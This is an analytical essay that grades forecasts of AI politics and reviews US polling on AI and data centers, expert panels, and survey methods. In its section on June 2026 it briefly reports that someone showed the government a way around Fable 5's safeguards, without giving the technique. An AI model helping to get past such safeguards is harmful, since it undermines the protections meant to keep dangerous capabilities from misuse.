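Results from a series with constant wording are similar but less dramatic. In 2025, 12% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more good than harm. That December, traders in Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* gave a 33% chance that the figure would reach at least 13%. It fell to 9%, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). The market's Brier score is 0.11, which is respectable for one question with about a dozen traders.

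Salience has hardly changed in the meantime. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that less than 0.5% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem from May to July 2026, and 1% did from August to October. Yet ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society in an October poll.

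Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, also made a forecast of AI's salience that looks somewhat too high. Cotra's median for December 2026 was 2%, with a 20% chance of less than 1% and a 20% chance of more than 7%. The autumn polls are at the bottom edge of that range. Cotra also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by 4 points, with a 20% chance that pessimists would lead by more than 10. That forecast started from a poll by the analyst David Shor, and only a poll with similar methods could fairly settle it. Judged by a poll with YouGov's wording, it would be far off.

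The boldest forecast of the Gallup measure, Metaculus' estimate for January 2028, cannot be checked yet. It was 19.3% in August 2025 and had fallen to 11.7% by July 2026. To reach even the lower figure, the share would have to grow nearly twelvefold from its October level in 15 months. Such a jump is possible, since hardly anyone named the coronavirus in January 2020 and more than 40% of Americans did in April. A small chance of a jump like that would justify a high average forecast, because a few very large values pull an average up. But Metaculus' estimate is a median, which a small chance alone would not raise much. Either the forecasters think such a jump is about as likely as not, or they are repeating the mistake of 2025 on a larger scale.

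### Predictions in the State of AI Report

The longest run of published predictions comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Each edition contains a few predictions for the next 12 months and grades for the previous ones. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

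The report files 14 of them under policy or geopolitics: five hits, five partial hits and four misses. The labels are loose, though. One of the five hits is a research breakthrough by a Chinese laboratory, and another is AI companies changing how they collect data. Only 12 of the 69 clearly depend on what governments, international bodies, politicians or voters do:

| Due | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
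| 2019 | A rich democracy blocks an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine-learning company | Miss |
| 2019 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes an explicit part of the US-China trade war | Miss |
| 2023 | An elected American, British or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 2024 | Authorities investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the US election | Partial |
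| 2024 | American or British competition regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
| 2024 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2025 | A state's investment of over $10 billion in a US lab prompts a national security review | Partial |
| 2025 | The EU applies its AI Act more softly than expected | Partial |
| 2026 | An AI-driven attack leads to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN | Partial |
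| 2026 | "AI neutrality" emerges as a foreign policy doctrine | Miss |
| 2026 | Opposition to data centers sways some midterm or governors' elections | Partial |
| 2026 | Trump bans state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | Partial |

Only two of the 12 predictions were correct, compared with 31 of the other 57. One of the two predicted that little would happen. The other required only that regulators open an inquiry, which is among the easiest things for them to do. Every prediction that a government would do something new and specific was at least partly wrong.

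Several of the partial hits look generous. The report's comment on the predicted investigation over election misuse is "Not yet, but there's still time", which describes a miss. The predicted investment by a foreign state did not happen either, since the deals were for data centers and not for stakes in a lab. Authors tend to grade their own predictions leniently, and some prediction markets have the same weakness. For example, Manifold's *8. AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms*, priced at 63% in March 2026, will resolve according to how the Forbes writer who made the prediction grades it.

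Two of the forecasts deserve better grades than they received, because they were right about the direction of policy but early. The prediction about chipmakers was wrong for 2019, but in May 2020 the US government moved to stop foreign chipmakers that used American technology, above all Taiwan's TSMC, from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. The prediction about the EU's AI Act received half credit in October 2025, and a month later the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main obligations.

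The prediction about Trump shows how an extra condition can spoil a good forecast, in this case perhaps the best of the political ones. Trump did issue an order in December 2025, using litigation and the threat of lost funding against state AI laws. But the prediction also required a Supreme Court ruling on the order, and there was none by the time the grade was due. Cases usually take years to reach the Court, so this condition was very unlikely to be met. If the order had a 60% chance and such a quick ruling a 5% chance given the order, the combined prediction had a 3% chance.

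If the 33 hits had fallen at random among the 69 predictions, a group of 12 would contain two or fewer, as this one does, only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes that someone picked the 12 before seeing the grades, and the boundaries of the group are debatable. For example, it could also include the correct prediction that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm on time, since regulators had a large part in that. Under the report's own labels, there are five hits in 14, and a result that bad would occur by chance about one time in four. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, nobody can calculate their calibration or Brier scores. An author who deliberately picks long shots should also expect many misses, and an annual report has good reason to pick interesting predictions.

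The nine predictions for 2027 have less to do with high politics than those for 2026. Only one requires a legislature to act. It is the prediction that a US state will pass a law making businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents.

### Foretell and the markets on SB 1047

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried to ask forecasting questions that were both interesting and possible to settle. Its Foretell project, which began in 2020, asked a crowd for forecasts about technology and security policy. According to CSET's summary, the researchers wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations over the following five years. In the first, the two countries remain in a tense balance. In the second, tensions subside while a global AI industry grows. In the third, globalization breaks down and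 AI becomes increasingly national. The crowd then forecast measurable quantities that would move differently in each scenario, so that near-term answers could indicate which one was coming. The project became part of a larger government-supported forecasting program in 2022.

Grading a forecast of this kind means judging whether the crowd was right about an indicator, such as a trade figure, and whether the researchers were right that the indicator tracks the scenario. The crowd's forecast is easy to check, but the link to the scenario is not, because the scenarios have no resolution criteria. Even an excellent Brier score on the indicators would not settle which scenario had come true. The five years ended in 2025, and a reader could make a decent case for either a tense balance or a breakdown of globalization, since American export controls on chips existed alongside a great deal of trade.

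California's Senate Bill 1047 had a much clearer outcome. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety measures against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Traders could bet on the outcome throughout, so market prices provide dated probabilities, which the State of AI predictions lack.

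It is less obvious which day's price to grade. A price from July covers both passage and signature, while a price from September covers only the governor's decision. Newsom vetoed the bill, though he vetoes only about one in six, so a forecaster who relied on that base rate and gave the veto 17% would have a Brier score of 0.69. Better evidence was available by September 17, when Newsom said publicly that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. A trader who raised the chance of a veto that day was reading the news competently. That is a useful skill, but a good price in the last week doesn't show that anyone foresaw in the spring how California would react to AI.

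### Three decisions that mattered

Grading published forecasts leaves out important events that forecasters never asked about. One can also start from events and look for forecasts of them. Three official actions are reasonable test cases. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2026, President Trump announced a dialogue on AI with China after a summit with President Xi. On September 29 of that year, technology leaders signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump described as a "constitution".

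None of the questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey or the State of AI Report's 69 predictions were about any of these actions. This is very weak evidence about forecasters in general, since Metaculus, Manifold and many newsletters carry predictions that neither list includes, and some of them may have been right. Finding one correct prediction would not prove much either, because with thousands of forecasts in circulation, some will match almost any event. A fair test would have to count the similar forecasts that failed.

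Even a careful forecaster could not have predicted the timing or margin of the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The House had passed the moratorium in May. Two days before the Senate vote, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a weaker version, and a day later Blackburn abandoned the deal. The final count also exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. A forecaster who took the count as proof that Washington had given up on overriding the states would have been badly surprised by Trump's order five months later. The State of AI Report, published in October 2025, anticipated such a move.

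The Accord's form was easier to foresee than its timing, though still far from certain. Seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House under President Biden in July 2023, and the State of AI Report correctly predicted for 2024 that global governance would remain voluntary. Someone who extended that pattern would have expected pledges before binding law. But Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in June 2026 his administration had used compulsion against Anthropic.

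Talks with China on AI also had a precedent. Biden and Xi agreed to hold them in November 2023, and delegations from the two governments met in Geneva the following May. Leaders like to have something to announce at a summit, and officials plan summits well in advance. A forecaster could therefore have given a fairly high chance of an AI dialogue if Trump and Xi met, long before anyone could say whether the meeting would go well.

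In all three cases, the precedent would have helped predict the kind of action but hardly at all its date. The State of AI Report's early predictions about chipmakers and the EU are consistent with this. But both patterns come from reasoning after the fact, when precedents are easy to find because the outcome is known.

### Learning from so few questions

Unbiased forecasters of public concern are as likely to guess too high as too low, so the single overestimate in 2025 is almost no evidence of bias. If the median forecast is also too high in each of the next four years, unbiased forecasters would have had only about a 3% chance of producing such a run. Finding out whether people interested in AI systematically overestimate its salience will take several more annual surveys, or fewer if the errors are very large.

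Asking more questions each year helps less than it seems to. When n questions have an average correlation of r between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten questions about AI politics in 2026 with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10 / 3.7, or fewer than three. A correlation of that size is plausible, since one serious accident could decide several of them.

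Selection bias is the more serious problem, because adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce it. Question writers choose events that would be news, and most news is a departure from the status quo. The low hit rate for new government action may therefore reflect their choices as much as any error about politics. Even so, the record so far supports betting against a striking published prediction that a government will do a particular thing about AI within a year, at least in the exact form stated.

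Choosing questions by a rule would remove much of the selection bias. For example, forecasters could give a probability for every AI bill that reaches a governor's desk in a given year. SB 1047 would then be one entry among many, alongside little-known bills, and the results would be available within months. This would test forecasts of ordinary legislation, but not forecasts of nationalizations or treaties.

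## What opinion polls and survey experiments predict

Graded forecasts of AI politics are scarce, but polls about AI are plentiful. A poll measures opinion only on the days when people answer it, so a forecaster who bases a prediction on one has to assume that opinion will stay the same or keep moving in the same direction, and that people will act on what they told the pollster. The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested the last assumption, because data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, had become a campaign issue and in some places were on the ballot.

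### How wording changes the answer

How important an issue appears to be to voters depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In October 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues. The same month, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026) and NBC's exit poll (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*) produced figures between these two or above them.

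| Poll (2026) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August to October | The country's most important problem, in the respondent's own words | 1% technology |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, eve of the election | Importance of limiting data center construction | 42% very important or most important |
| Pew, October | Importance of AI to the respondent's vote | 44% very important |
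| NBC News exit poll, November | Role of data centers in the respondent's vote for Congress | 23% crucial, another 33% major |

Some of the spread comes from the subject, since a person can worry about AI and not about data centers. More of it probably comes from whether the question makes people choose. In the Gallup and NBC polls, voters had to pick AI over inflation and every other issue. Pew's respondents rated each issue separately and could call all 16 very important. Pew's percentages add up to about eight such ratings per voter, so the average issue got 51%, and AI got less than that. The exit poll figures also look smaller next to those for other issues. In early results from CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

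The figure to use depends on the event being forecast. A party choosing the main theme of a national campaign should look at the low numbers, because a subject that 3% of voters put first is unlikely to decide an election. A mayor deciding whether to approve a data center has more reason to look at another Pew question, in which 61% of voters said they disliked political leaders who support building data centers nearby and 8% said they liked them.

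Reason argues that the 3% is misleading because voters object to data centers mainly over the risk of higher electricity prices, so many people who named the cost of living were partly complaining about data centers. That may be true of some voters, but it is hard to test, and the surge in fuel prices since the war with Iran began in February was another obvious reason to worry about the cost of living.

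### Party differences and the trend in 2026

In Pew's survey, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34% of those who backed Republicans. Democratic supporters' ratings were about 13 points higher on average across all 16 issues, so only about seven points of the gap are specific to AI. AI ranked ninth among Democratic supporters and twelfth among Republican ones. The seven-point estimate depends on the choice of issues, since Pew's list included several, such as climate policy and investigations into Trump, that matter far more to Democrats.

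Democrats and Republicans differ less on what they want done. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, which the center takes as a sign that AI is relatively free of partisanship. But it is much wider than the 24-point gap on the first question, which shows that the parties divide more when a question names two politicians.

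Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July. The center's second report shows that they had become more opposed to the data centers AI companies need, while their views of AI had changed little on average. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42% to about 40%, and the share who wanted more regulation went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were within the margin of error.

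Later polls found even higher opposition. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, gives 65% for August, and NBC's exit poll found 76%. These figures don't form a clear trend, partly because the exit poll covered voters instead of all adults. Also, a quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and 81% of those who took a side were already opposed. If the exit poll offered no middle option, its 76% may not reflect a further rise.

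When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. Utility bills came up in 10% of answers, less often than Reason's account would suggest. Worry about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year, according to a poll in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Only 13% of the August answers expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry, so the data center polls are a doubtful guide to how people would react to transformative AI. A company could remove some of these objections by building elsewhere or paying for its own power, but neither would help someone who had lost their job to an AI system.

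### Whether AI decided any votes

Voters decided directly on 41 local ballot measures about data centers, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning limits. Reason counts 39 as wins for opponents of data centers, while TPM says voters approved 40. Anyone who had read the opinion polls could have predicted roughly this result, especially since places that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole.

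It is much harder to show that AI changed anyone's choice between candidates. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centers intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democrats were campaigning against data centers, so some voters may have adopted that opinion from a candidate they already preferred.

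According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly Republican. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), with almost 80,000 respondents, provides a rough upper limit on how many Republicans switched parties over the issue. Republicans made up 33% of voters, and 6% of them chose a Democrat, so the defectors were about 2% of the electorate. Even if all of them switched because of data centers, which is very unlikely, the national margin would have moved by four points. Independents were another 33% of voters and favored Democrats by 56% to 39%. AI could have swayed more of them, but so could fuel prices, the war and a president with 38% approval.

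Some of the 23% of voters who called data centers crucial in the exit poll may have voted as they always have, so the figure does not measure how many votes the issue changed. When voters picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News (2026) explained the Democrats' win by pointing to the same economic issues that had helped Trump in 2024.

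Campaign results are no easier to interpret. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer distinguished candidates from one another. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to run such ads. The president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that tax breaks for data centers had cost Jon Husted his Senate seat in Ohio. That could be true, but Husted lost by about five points in a year when his party lost almost everywhere, so his defeat is weak evidence for it.

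Given these results, a forecaster could reasonably expect a state referendum on AI to follow the polls, but a congressional election to follow them only loosely.

### Experiments on messages and job loss

Polls can't show what would change people's minds, so some researchers run experiments. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity). Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message scores well if respondents often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

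Messages about jobs scored highest, while those about children came second and had the most consistent results. Existential risk scored lowest overall but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, about AI as a therapist, lowered the average for mental health, so the order of the lower-ranked themes depends somewhat on the wording of individual messages.

The method measures only relative appeal, so one theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had strongly moved every respondent or none had moved anybody. The test supports the claim that jobs are a better campaign theme than extinction, but it doesn't show how far either would shift opinion. People who choose a message on a screen also won't necessarily act on it. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed it. Even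 Trippenbach and colleagues, who favor mobilizing the public, report that people in their focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, and that many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The six themes did not include data centers, which a year later were the part of AI that American voters were most visibly fighting over. An experiment can rank only the concerns its designers think of, and if they choose from concerns people already have, they may well leave out ones that emerge later.

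A more direct test would show people a future of widespread job losses and then ask what they want the government to do. *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, came close to this with three survey experiments on American workers. Zhang gave some of them information about the present and future effects of automation on employment. It convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang ran these experiments before ChatGPT existed, and reading about job losses is a far weaker experience than living through them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who become alarmed about AI and jobs will demand any particular policy.

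### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Zhang also helped run a two-wave survey that captured the effects of a real event, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the waves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022, and from 504 a year later.

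| Officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These changes are much too large to be sampling error. The 18-point increase in support for regulation is about six times its standard error. The party gap also halved, from 32 points to 16, so in this case a shock brought the parties closer together. Hatz and colleagues admit that other events of that year may have contributed. The figures are also totals for each wave, so they don't show how many individual officials changed their minds.

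About 76% of the local officials favored retraining for workers, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial, and 58% disagreed. If local officials still think this way when many people start losing their jobs to AI, they are more likely to offer retraining than cash payments. But most of them did not expect to make decisions about AI within the next few years, and people can quickly change their minds about spending in an emergency, as Congress did in 2020.

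Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect further substantial jumps in support for regulation, because advances in AI tend to be sudden. Annenberg's panel gives some reason for doubt. Its second wave began a few days after the US government's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, when AI was far more capable than in 2023, yet views on regulation had not measurably changed since the winter. People may react strongly when they first encounter a technology and much less to later improvements. Support for regulation in general is also already at 74%, so it has little room to rise.

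### Whether present attitudes will last

Some people who worry about advanced AI believe that none of these results reveal much about the future. People who answer polls today are thinking of chatbots, data centers and films. They might feel differently about an AI system that pursued its own goals for weeks and did most jobs better than humans. On this view, many of those who now dismiss the danger do so because they think such a system is too far off to matter, not because they think it would be safe, so its arrival would remove their reason for calm. Alarm could then spread quickly as worried people persuaded their friends, as happened with Covid-19 in early 2020.

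Some evidence suggests that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a comparison of forecasts in which experts and the public agreed on only 9% of the questions about AI capabilities. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Many poll respondents are therefore giving their opinion of a milder future than experts expect. However, this argument undermines every forecast of public opinion, including forecasts of panic. Attitudes could improve if very capable AI made goods much cheaper, or if unemployment turned out to be tolerable.

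Current attitudes toward AI may persist if people interpret new events through their existing loyalties. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on polarized issues, people tend to adopt their party leaders' views and rely less on the arguments. Climate change is often cited as a warning because Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on it while the scientific evidence grew stronger.

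Trust in institutions may work in a similar way. The AI Index reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share at 81%. Southeast Asian countries, where this trust is highest, are also the most optimistic about AI. If trust in government makes people more optimistic, announcing strict safety rules might reassure fewer people in the United States than in Singapore. But faster economic growth could explain both the trust and the optimism, and favorable opinion can change quickly. In India, the share of people who say AI makes them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025.

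In the United States, party loyalty does not yet seem to keep attitudes toward AI stable. Republican opposition to data centers rose by 15 points in four months even though Trump championed them throughout 2026. This is weaker evidence against the influence of party leaders than it looks, because other Republicans were sending the opposite message. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", said it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. The persistence argument therefore depends on a further prediction, that the parties will eventually take opposite sides on AI and keep to them.

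Covid-19 supports both views. Almost everyone thought the virus was important within weeks, and within months party had become one of the best predictors of what Americans thought the government should do about it. A forecaster who expects transformative AI to follow the same course should allow for a sudden jump in how much people care, and give current party loyalties more weight when predicting what they will want the government to do.

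### What panel data could settle

Most polls interview different people each time, so they measure only net change. A 12-point rise in opposition to data centers could mean that 12% of people turned against them, or that 30% did while 18% stopped opposing them. A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show which happened.

Between the two waves of Annenberg's panel, people's answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, and their answers about data centers had a correlation of 0.55. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else. The correlation of 0.64 could mean that opinions really changed, or that people with settled opinions answered a little carelessly each time.

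The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how a third interview can separate the two. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on, then

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

stability from first to third = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion, and stability is the correlation between people's real opinions at the two dates. Suppose r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.64. If r₁₃ is also 0.64, reliability is 0.64 and stability is 1, so people's opinions have not shifted relative to one another and all the inconsistency in their answers is noise. If r₁₃ is only 0.41, reliability is 1 and stability is 0.41, so people are changing their minds and those changes accumulate. The method assumes that the question is equally reliable each time and that errors in one interview are unrelated to errors in the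 next.

The correlation between people's earlier and later answers could stay high even if everyone's opinion shifted equally, so researchers would also need to compare average opinion and check whose views changed. Suppose AI caused a wave of layoffs between two interviews. If the persistence argument is right, people's party and trust in institutions before the layoffs would predict who turned against AI, and their old opinions would still predict their new ones well. If present attitudes mean little, opinion would shift in both parties, most of all among people who had felt the effects, and earlier answers would predict later ones much less well.

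A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly could also help show whether using AI changes their minds about it. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This could be because familiarity reassures people or because optimists use AI more.

The main obstacle to learning how displaced workers react is sample size. If 1% of Annenberg's 1,241 panelists lost their jobs to AI, that would be about 12 people, and a percentage based on so few has a margin of error of about 28 points. Researchers would have to recruit many more people in the most exposed occupations and interview them before the layoffs begin.

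## What expert panels and forecasting sites expect

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects experts' predictions rather than the opinions that polls collect. Most of its questions are about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, but a few are about governments.

### How the panel works

When Murphy and colleagues described LEAP in November 2025, its 339 experts were highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists from nonprofit organizations. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public take the same surveys for comparison. The superforecasters are a useful addition because they proved themselves by forecasting geopolitical events, while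 the experts may be no better than other well-informed citizens at predicting what policymakers will do.

Panelists state a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity, they give three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. One question was about the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median of the experts' middle values was 18% and the median of their lowest values was 9%, which amounts to a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%.

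For many questions in the ninth survey, panelists also gave two conditional forecasts, one assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one assuming that it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists and other groups that used similar scenarios. In the paper's summary, slow progress includes AI that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots that can unload the dishwasher in some homes. Rapid progress includes AI that compresses years of research into months or days, and robots that can help in any home or factory.

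Even the "slow" scenario involves substantial progress from 2025. No scenario describes a halt, so a panelist who expected governments to freeze AI at its 2025 level would have to choose "slow". The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it, so a law that only restricted its use would not change which scenario came true.

### When a government will restrict a release

In the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, experts estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

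These figures imply a fairly constant annual chance of a restriction. If none has happened by 2028, the chance of one in the next two years is 25/75, or one third, about 18% a year. If none has happened by 2030, the chance over the next four years is one half, about 16% a year. An expert who expected governments to face more pressure as AI improved would have given a rising annual chance. But each figure is a separate median, so perhaps no panelist held exactly this view.

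The experts also seem to have expected governments to act before a disaster. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031. The experts gave a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030, so even if every disaster led to one, disasters could explain only about 16 of those 50 percentage points. The other 34 would have to come from governments acting on smaller incidents, test results or fear.

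Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was the EU's AI Act, because its Article 93 powers would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

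### Two near misses in June 2026

The United States used export controls before the European powers took effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. On the evening of June 12, the company received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model without its safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models off for everyone.

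Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it called the technique narrow and the resulting discoveries minor. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic worked with officials on a system to detect and block such bypass attempts.

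The directive came a few days too late to count for the LEAP question. If it had come on June 8, it would have kept Fable 5 from the public and probably settled the question, although someone could still have disputed whether a national security order counts as one made on safety grounds.

A closer case followed within two weeks, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback on them. OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary and said it should not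 become the "long-term default".

This time the timing met the criteria, but it is doubtful whether a request that a company chooses to accept counts as a government restriction. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch GPT-5.6 and related models to see whether official action met its criteria. If no clearer case arises by 2028, a 25% forecast for that date would have a Brier score of 0.56 if the request counts and 0.06 if it does not.

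Panelists who expected voluntary restraint to replace state action could therefore get an excellent score in a country where customers needed government clearance to use a new model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the American system an "informal" licensing regime. Informal pressure may even make the outcome LEAP asked about less likely, because a government that can get what it wants by asking has less need to issue an order.

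A question about results rather than legal form might have covered both cases. One example is whether a company would keep a leading model from the general public for at least ten days at a government's request or order. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks, and OpenAI expected a similar wait for GPT-5.6. The weakness of such a question is that governments can make requests privately and companies may not reveal them.

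### Democratic backsliding

The ninth survey also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, as classified by the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two are now, China and Russia. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more, which would mean that two of today's eight largest democracies had become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more. Panelists who gave higher counts argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

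The two forecasts are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI has a large effect. The forecast that doesn't assume rapid progress is a median of two authoritarian states, while the 25% is the chance of four or more. Experts might have given four or more a substantial chance even without rapid progress, since a median of two still leaves some chance of a much higher count.

The experts also gave a surprisingly low probability to a wave of democratic failures. If all eight democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) faced the same risk independently, each would need a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian for the chance of two or more doing so to be 25%. The chance of three or more would then be 6%, close to the experts' 5%. But if the danger comes from rapid AI progress, it would affect all eight at about the same time, so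 the risks would not be independent and three or more failures should be more likely than 6%. Either the experts thought the danger was concentrated in two or three countries, or they gave too little weight to the shared cause.

Forecasts of catastrophe can depend on political forecasts. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Some panelists who thought such a catastrophe unlikely expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to adopt protective rules first. If governments respond to warnings as inconsistently as they did to earlier disasters, those panelists' estimates are too low.

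### Uncertainty and disagreement among experts

A median hides how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues measured both for LEAP's first three surveys. They estimated a full range of outcomes from each expert's answers, pooled the ranges, and divided the variance of the result (a measure of its spread) into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means

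Across all questions that let panelists express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between forecasters.

For example, suppose two experts forecast the share of Americans who will call AI the country's top problem. One expects 4% and the other 12%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. The variance within each forecast is 4², or 16. The two means each lie 4 points from their average of 8%, so the variance between them is also 16. The pooled forecast therefore has a total variance of 32 and a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 points.

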